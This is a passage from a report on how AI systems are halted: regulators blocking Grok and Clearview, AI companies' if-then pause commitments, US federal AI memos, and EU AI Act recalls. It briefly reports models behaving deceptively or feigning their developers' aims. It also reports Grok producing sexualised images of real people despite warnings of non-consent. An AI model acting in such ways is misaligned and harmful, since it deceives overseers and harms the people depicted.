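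In July 2026, *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, 2026) reported that an AI system at the Danish intelligence agency PET was closed after security problems were discovered. According to a Danish social media post about TET's latest report on PET, relayed in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*, the system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting.

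These accounts show that the system was closed and give the general cause, but they don't establish who decided to close it. Støyva's headline attributes the closure to the oversight body, while the post mentions only a shutdown. It is also unclear whether PET may switch the system back on, and after what repairs. If the description of the fault is right, members of the public could not have found it, because they had no access to the system. A stop clause for such a service depends almost entirely on inspectors who do have access.

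### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and to xAI, the company that develops Grok, on January 3 and 8, 2026, demanding effective safeguards. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator considered this inadequate because a victim can report an image only after it exists. It restricted access to Grok on January 11.

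Indonesia had blocked the chatbot a day earlier. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems.

Each government could have access blocked inside its country without waiting for xAI to obey, which makes a halt fast but incomplete. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and the system kept running for the rest of the world.

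Malaysia required effective safeguards, particularly for women and children, before Grok could return, and restored access on January 23 after X introduced further measures. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken. The ministry called the return conditional, promised to keep testing the safeguards and warned it would block Grok again if X broke its promises. Both governments decided for themselves whether to restore access, but neither is known to have published a standard that the chatbot had to meet, such as a maximum share of harmful requests it could fulfil.

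The companies' fixes were narrow. On January 9, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the social network, but anyone could still use Grok's separate app. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. *Guardian* reporters then found that they could still use the separate version of Grok to make videos of clothed women stripping to bikinis, and could post the videos on X.

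Reuters reporters tested Grok again in late January, after its return to Malaysia. They uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, and the chatbot still produced sexualised versions in response to most of their requests, even when they warned it that the person had not consented. Grok therefore still had the ability to make such images. X had mostly restricted who could use that ability, through which product and in which country. The reporters worked from the United States and Britain, so their results do not show what Grok would have done for a user in Malaysia.

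A narrow fix of this kind may be a lawful answer to a national order, since Malaysia cannot demand safeguards for users in Britain. But it does little to protect a Malaysian woman if someone abroad edits her photograph. An exit condition based on the harm would require tests of every version of the product that can process her photograph, wherever the user is.

### Clearview AI stays out of reach

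Clearview AI, a company in New York, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data about people in their countries and to delete what it had. Britain's authority issued a similar order and fined the company about £7.5 million. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million.

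The Cross-Border Data Forum questions whether OpenAI's €15 million fine was proportionate, since it came close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview, which many critics accuse of mass surveillance. The companies differed even more in how they responded to regulators. OpenAI negotiated, changed its service and provided a guarantee for the full fine while it went to court, while Clearview mostly treated the European orders as not applying to it.

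The French authority first told Clearview to stop in November 2021 and received no answer. When it fined Clearview in October 2022, it gave the company two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. In April 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the penalty.

Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the European Union. The GDPR covers companies abroad if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and several authorities have found that Clearview does so. A British tribunal sided with the company in October 2023 because its customers were foreign police and security bodies, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision two years later. The legal argument for jurisdiction is fairly strong, but the fines are hard to collect because Clearview keeps its assets in the United States,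 where courts are generally reluctant to enforce other countries' fines. In the deterrence model B > q × S, regulators have raised the sanction S several times, while the chance q that Clearview ever pays has stayed close to zero.

Being abroad protects some companies more than others. The Garante also blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose developers maintained that European law did not apply to them. The block was still in place in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. DeepSeek needs Italian users to do business in Italy, and an authority can at least make the service harder for them to reach. Clearview needs only Italians' photographs, which it can collect from public websites without having any operations in Italy for the Garante to shut down.

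European authorities have therefore looked for people and organisations within their reach. Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview's tool unlawfully, and the Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands could expect heavy fines if they did the same. Such measures can keep the product out of Europe, but they don't affect the database. The Dutch authority also said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could matter to executives who want to travel to Europe, even if the company never pays its fines.

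There is no public sign that Clearview has deleted Europeans' photographs in response to these orders. If it said it had, the authorities could do little to check, because its servers, records and staff are all in another country.

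## 2023 to 2025: AI companies promise to pause

Regulators and courts imposed the stops described so far. In September 2023 AI developers began writing stop clauses into their own policies, promising to pause if a model became more dangerous than their safeguards could handle. These if-then commitments were voluntary and mostly concerned catastrophes that had not happened, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

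### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024):

1. Name a dangerous capability. A chatbot might take the place of the expert adviser that most would-be terrorists lack.
2. Set a capability threshold. The model might cross it if its advice gave a malicious person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
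3. Test whether the model is near the threshold.
4. State the safeguards that such a model needs. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal its weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.
5. Stop if the safeguards are missing. The developer may not release the model, or even store it, until they are ready. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

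The third step is the hardest. A direct test would mean letting novices build and release weapons, so researchers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn where advice helps most. The most common tests are sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which are much cheaper. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

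Developers also need a warning before a model reaches the threshold, because they test only at intervals. They measure these intervals in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic's first policy required a test after every fourfold increase and aimed for warnings at a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. At worst, a model that just missed the warning at one test would have two thirds of the threshold's effective compute at the next. Google DeepMind's first policy used a factor of six for both the test interval and the warning, so a model could reach the threshold just as the next test was due.

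These margins were less solid than they appear. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that by October 2024 its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul summit

The framework came largely from METR, then called ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested that for extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, a developer might promise to pause indefinitely until safety science caught up.

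Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from ARC Evals. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed Claude 2, its chatbot at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

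If a model triggered a warning test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

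The policy was weaker for models already on sale. If Anthropic learned that it had underestimated such a model, it would stop supplying new customers, but it expected to keep serving existing ones in most cases. Regulators such as Italy's Garante had instead cut off existing users first.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The framework defined deployment as release for outside use, so OpenAI could apparently keep using a "high" model internally.

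Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on May 17, 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the framework, if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore do more testing instead of stopping. A forum post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, criticised the lack of firm commitments. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind softened the wording further, writing that its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

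Four days after Google DeepMind's first policy appeared, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below a threshold, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The commitments left each company to set its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and publish it before a summit in France in early 2025. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that have adopted a safety framework.

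In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower ratings. It required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and required staff to "halt further development" at "Critical" until the company had specified adequate safeguards. That clause alone would let work resume once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, but another passage required them to be in place during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, listed the activities that needed safeguards against misuse of a dangerous model, and further development was not among them.

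| Policy | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause until security measures are in place | Same safeguards as for release | Delay until safeguards withstand expert attacks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Stop if risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Possible limits on access | Stop if risk is above "medium" after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Hold, or add protocols | Monitoring or restrictions at higher safeguard levels | Hold, or add protocols |
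| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No development if risk stays above the threshold | No separate rule | No deployment if risk stays above the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt at "Critical" | Safeguards before large-scale use, for "High" hacking ability | Safeguards required at "High" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security for the weights, but no release safeguards | Safeguards before large-scale use, for models that speed up AI research | Safeguards required |

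The largest gap in these promises is internal use, because a model that is stolen or acts against its developer's wishes can do harm before any customer has used it.

### The case for conditional promises

Karnofsky's main argument is that if-then commitments let people act together without agreeing on how near the danger is. People who expect dangerous models soon can support a commitment because it will soon require strong safeguards, while people who think such models are decades away, or impossible, can support it because it will require little more than some testing. The second group would have to change their minds to support an immediate pause.

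The commitments also help a company plan. If it expects a model to cross the threshold in two years, it knows which safeguards it must build by then. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. If companies can sell powerful models only with strong safeguards, they may start to compete on safeguards.

Karnofsky presented voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation that might follow once companies had learned what worked. That partly happened. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky did not expect promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and argued that the law should be stricter than the rules developers would choose for themselves.

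### The company as its own judge

Rite Aid judged its own system under its order but could not change the order. A developer that makes an if-then commitment writes the test, sets the threshold and judges the result, and can also amend the commitment.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. An internal advisory group made recommendations, but the company's leadership appointed its members and could act without it. The board could overrule the leadership. Anthropic required its board to approve policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. These checks can catch a careless decision, but all of them are within the company or its governance structure.

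A company's power to judge its own models matters most when a result would be expensive for it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's earlier policies gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or a pause. An ambiguous test makes it easier to defend a decision not to declare a crossing.

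Amendments can also remove a trigger altogether. In February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) restated that it would release only models rated "medium" or below. Less than ten weeks later, it replaced the rating scale and took persuasion off the list of risks that could block a release. Under the old framework, a model that could sway elections as effectively as a nationally influential campaigner would have been too dangerous to release without further safeguards. OpenAI now planned to handle that risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It argued, plausibly, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, but no level of persuasive ability would now trigger a halt under the new framework.

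*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, takes the objection further. It suggests that if people had written thresholds in 2020, they would have included a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and companies carried on, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The thought experiment is a fair warning that a danger can look more acceptable once it arrives, but it doesn't show that the imagined thresholds would have been good ones. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a policy that nobody could revise would preserve those mistakes.

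### Clauses for when a rival goes ahead

A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. ARC Evals therefore suggested in 2023 that a developer could reserve the right to continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to prevent them, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

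The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The company would consult governments first. A footnote added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

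The second version, in October 2024, was much wider. According to Williams and Freund, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although many people had understood the promise to pause as binding.

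OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. Before making any adjustment, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

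The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, would still let OpenAI weaken them considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards let through one dangerous request in 1,000 and a rival's let through one in ten, OpenAI could let through one in eleven, about 90 times as many as before, and still meet the condition. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent that, but OpenAI itself estimates the risk. If attackers can already use the rival's model, any company can argue that another model with weak safeguards adds little risk.

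Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes rivals' safeguards in the ordinary assessment. If similarly capable models are already public with few protections, the company can treat that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. These clauses address a real problem, but they also make the strength of each promise depend on the least careful developer.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

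Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 14, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The first real test of the promise came on May 22, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before.

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result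 too close to the threshold to dismiss.

The company had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months earlier. They included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse the classifiers miss, and rapid responses to new ways of bypassing the safeguards. For Opus 4, it aimed these measures narrowly at weapons. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

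Anthropic did not have to pause. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) explains that the company was supposed to delay deployment only if it could not put the protections in place right away. Anthropic judged that they were ready, so it could release the model. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold.

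The case supports part of Karnofsky's argument. The prospect of a delay gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards in advance, and Anthropic counted uncertainty against the model, much as the Rite Aid order did with missing evidence. But the company never had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing a finished product that it could not yet protect. Even before Anthropic dropped the commitment in 2026, Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to pause.

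Anthropic also relaxed an exit condition, the security standard, eight days before the release that required the company to meet it. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the change does not prove that the company's security would have failed the earlier version.

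Anthropic also fell short of an older promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It added thresholds for more dangerous abilities in March 2025, but according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

### How outsiders scored the promises

The most detailed comparison of the policies is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which development would pause.

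The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. These grades depend heavily on the panel's judgment, but the more mechanical scoring of the frameworks also produced low marks.

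Neither exercise shows whether companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight pledges they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study could credit only what companies disclosed, so some of those 11 may have had good security that they kept secret. But outsiders could not then tell which companies had met one of the main conditions for continuing.

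## 2024 to 2026: US agencies must stop using AI that lacks safeguards

The US government has also written a stop clause for its own agencies. It appears in a memo by Young (2024), then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance".

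Unlike an AI company, which can amend its own safety policy, an agency cannot amend this clause. But it decides which of its systems the clause covers, and one of its own officials can waive the requirements.

### What M-24-10 required

Before using a covered system, an agency had to assess its likely effects in writing and test it in conditions close to real use. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, test it again at least once a year and train the staff who acted on its output. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities and tell people when the AI had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, the agency had to offer them an appeal and a human alternative.

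The December deadline applied to any system that lacked the required practices, whether or not anyone had shown that it caused harm. Even an agency that had done all the paperwork had to stop using a system "as soon as is practicable" if its risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency could not reduce them enough. The memo did not define "acceptable". Such an agency also had to stop using a system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

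The condition for ending the deadline stop was unusually clear. The agency could switch the system back on without asking OMB once it had completed the missing practices.

An agency that was not ready could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Every agency also had to have a chief AI officer, who could waive a practice for a particular system. The officer had to conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval.

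### The first deadline

Most of the covered systems seem to have received extensions to the first deadline. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, on the federal website cio.gov, lists 227 covered systems as of December 16, 2024, and 206 extensions.

The 206 extensions would amount to 91% of the 227 systems, but the two figures probably do not describe the same set of systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2024) reported 39 covered systems and only five extensions. If the 227 included those 39, the other agencies would have had 201 extensions for only 188 systems. The full 2024 inventory eventually listed 351 covered systems, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of agencies' published lists by the think tank Brookings. On that count, the share is about 59%. Either share is hard to reconcile with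 another government page, *AI in Action*, which said OMB granted extensions "in select cases".

The same page reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered systems and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Only about half of the systems affecting rights had a way for people to appeal or opt out. Under the memo, an agency that had not completed even one required practice for a system had to stop using it or get an extension.

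DHS issued no waivers for its 29 deployed systems and judged 24 of them compliant. There appears to be no public count, for DHS or the whole government, of systems that agencies switched off because of the 2024 deadline.

### The replacement memo

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept the duty to stop. An agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a "high-impact" system does not comply with the minimum practices. The agency must also stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risks.

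| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Safety-impacting or rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Who can rule that a listed use is out of scope | Chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Extensions | One, of up to a year | No provision |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer, on the same grounds |
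| Pilots in real use | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

The new list of practices is shorter. Agencies must still test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals and accept feedback. They no longer have to consult affected communities or give people a general right to opt out.

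The change also gave agencies more time. Extensions under the old memo could last until December 1, 2025 at the latest, and the new deadline was four months later. A system that missed the first deadline could therefore run for another 16 months before its agency had to finish the work or switch it off.

Neither memo sets a penalty, and both state that they create no rights for the public. An agency that ignores the clause risks bad publicity and a response from OMB, which is also pressing it to use more AI.

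### Deciding that a system is out of scope

Both memos cover a system only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Both also list uses, such as identifying criminal suspects, that agencies must presume are covered unless an official decides otherwise.

The presumption weakened in 2025. According to Brookings, the earlier rules applied to listed uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under M-25-21, a listed use is presumed to be high-impact only if the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. An official who thinks it does not has largely decided that the use is not high-impact, and the presumption does not apply.

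The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445, or 12%, as high-impact, down from 16.5% a year earlier. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those subject to the safeguard rules in 2024, it found that 175 still were and that agencies had downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. The downgraded systems included software for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies moved eight other systems into the high-impact category.

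Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the site that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI system is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Her test would cover far more systems, including some trivial ones, but would leave officials less room to argue about which systems it covers.

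Agencies seem to apply the test differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact systems in April 2026. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. The two departments do different work, but much of it at both concerns people's health.

### The April 2026 deadline

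The inventories published by agencies early in 2026 suggested that many agencies were not ready. More than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. Agencies may have had safeguards that they didn't report, but the inventories give outsiders no evidence of them.

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of answers. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any system that fell short, but did not say how many there were. NASA said it had removed non-compliant systems and that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was not finished. The Environmental Protection Agency had a deployed high-impact system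 that did not yet meet all the requirements.

Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to "pre-deployment", where the requirements did not yet apply. The State Department retired one that had been in a pilot. The Department of Energy kept two Microsoft Copilot tools in use at a national laboratory but reclassified them as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

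Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy waived the independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so apparently needed no waiver. Agencies have hardly needed waivers, which have been widely criticized as a loophole, because an agency that rules a system out of scope avoids every required practice.

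The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had published no update at the time of FedScoop's report. DHS was then using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents photograph people and check their faces against government records. Rite Aid used facial recognition in a similar way in its shops, but a wrong match in Mobile Fortify can lead to detention.

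### Homeland Security's late inventory

DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers and deleted the information about its safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration, and ICE offered no public evidence that this one was.

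The department also retired three high-impact systems. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The others were a résumé screening tool and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water.

With the systems at Veterans Affairs and the State Department, that makes eight high-impact systems that agencies retired or moved back out of deployment in 2026. The clause may have caused some of these stops, but FedScoop reported no official statement tying any of them to missing safeguards. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE much. About 9% of all the uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired, so agencies also drop AI tools for ordinary reasons.

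Agencies must also publish plans for complying with the memos, but the plans add little information. EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* criticised the 2024 plans, and FedScoop could find only about 20 of the 2025 plans when it reported on them.

### A wider waiver

In September 2026 a new DHS directive gave the department's chief AI officer power to waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and its bans on other uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman objected that waivers need no independent review, never expire, and need not be disclosed to Congress or the public.

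The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy. That should include M-25-21, which requires the officer to justify a waiver of the minimum practices, report it to OMB and recertify it every year. The new power therefore matters most for the department's own bans, which have no such protection. There is no public record yet of the officer using the power.

### Hiring tools in Washington and New York

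M-25-21 lists hiring among the uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI for evaluating applicants usually falls outside that category. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI is not the principal basis for the decision.

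This is reasonable where the review happens. But if a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and an official reads only the top 50 files, the other 950 are rejected on the ranking alone. OPM's condition would not be met, yet the agency itself would have to notice this and class the tool as high-impact.

Employers also make that kind of judgment under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023 the city has enforced the law's ban on using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that roughly means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

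For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits at 391 employers, and the students found them at 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer may have no such tool or may have decided that its tool does not count. Outsiders cannot see whether an employer has such a tool or what it decided.

The 18 audits represent 4.6% of the 391 employers. If only 5% of the employers used a covered tool, about 92% of those complied. If half did, about 9% of those complied. The study therefore cannot show whether nearly all covered employers complied or very few did. Checking more websites would not help, because a regulator would need to know which employers use which tools, and how.

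Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. This means that each group's selection rate was at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool when an audit finds bias.

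In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement, which depended mostly on complaints. The city had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so a regulator that waits for complaints will seldom learn of a breach. The city had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

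## 2024 to 2026: Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The White House memos bind only federal agencies, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, also binds companies. Public authorities can order a company to stop selling or running an AI system in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere.

The two main measures are withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall. Under Article 3, a recall can aim to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it. If a hospital already uses a faulty diagnostic tool, a recall is needed to protect its patients, because withdrawal only keeps the tool from reaching other hospitals.

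### From suspicion to an EU-wide ban

The main procedure, in Article 79 of the EU AI Act, begins when a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to suspect a danger. That reason may come from the provider itself. *Chapter IX*, an annotated copy of the enforcement rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets out the deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. "High-risk" is the Act's term for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or with listed uses, such as hiring. The provider has 15 days to report an incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

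The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. For a high-risk system, it can demand the provider's documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Under the EU's general product rules, the operator normally gets at least ten working days to comment before an order, but in urgent cases the authority can issue the order first and hear the operator's comments afterwards. The operator can challenge the order in the national courts.

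If the operator does not do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the European Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other national authorities must restrict the system too. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission must decide under Article 81 whether it is justified, within six months of the notification. If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the first country must lift the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

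Suppose that in December 2027, just after the postponed rules for hiring tools start to apply, a company begins selling a tool that ranks job applicants. In January, rejected applicants give the Dutch authority good evidence that the tool marks women down.

| Step | Legal time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
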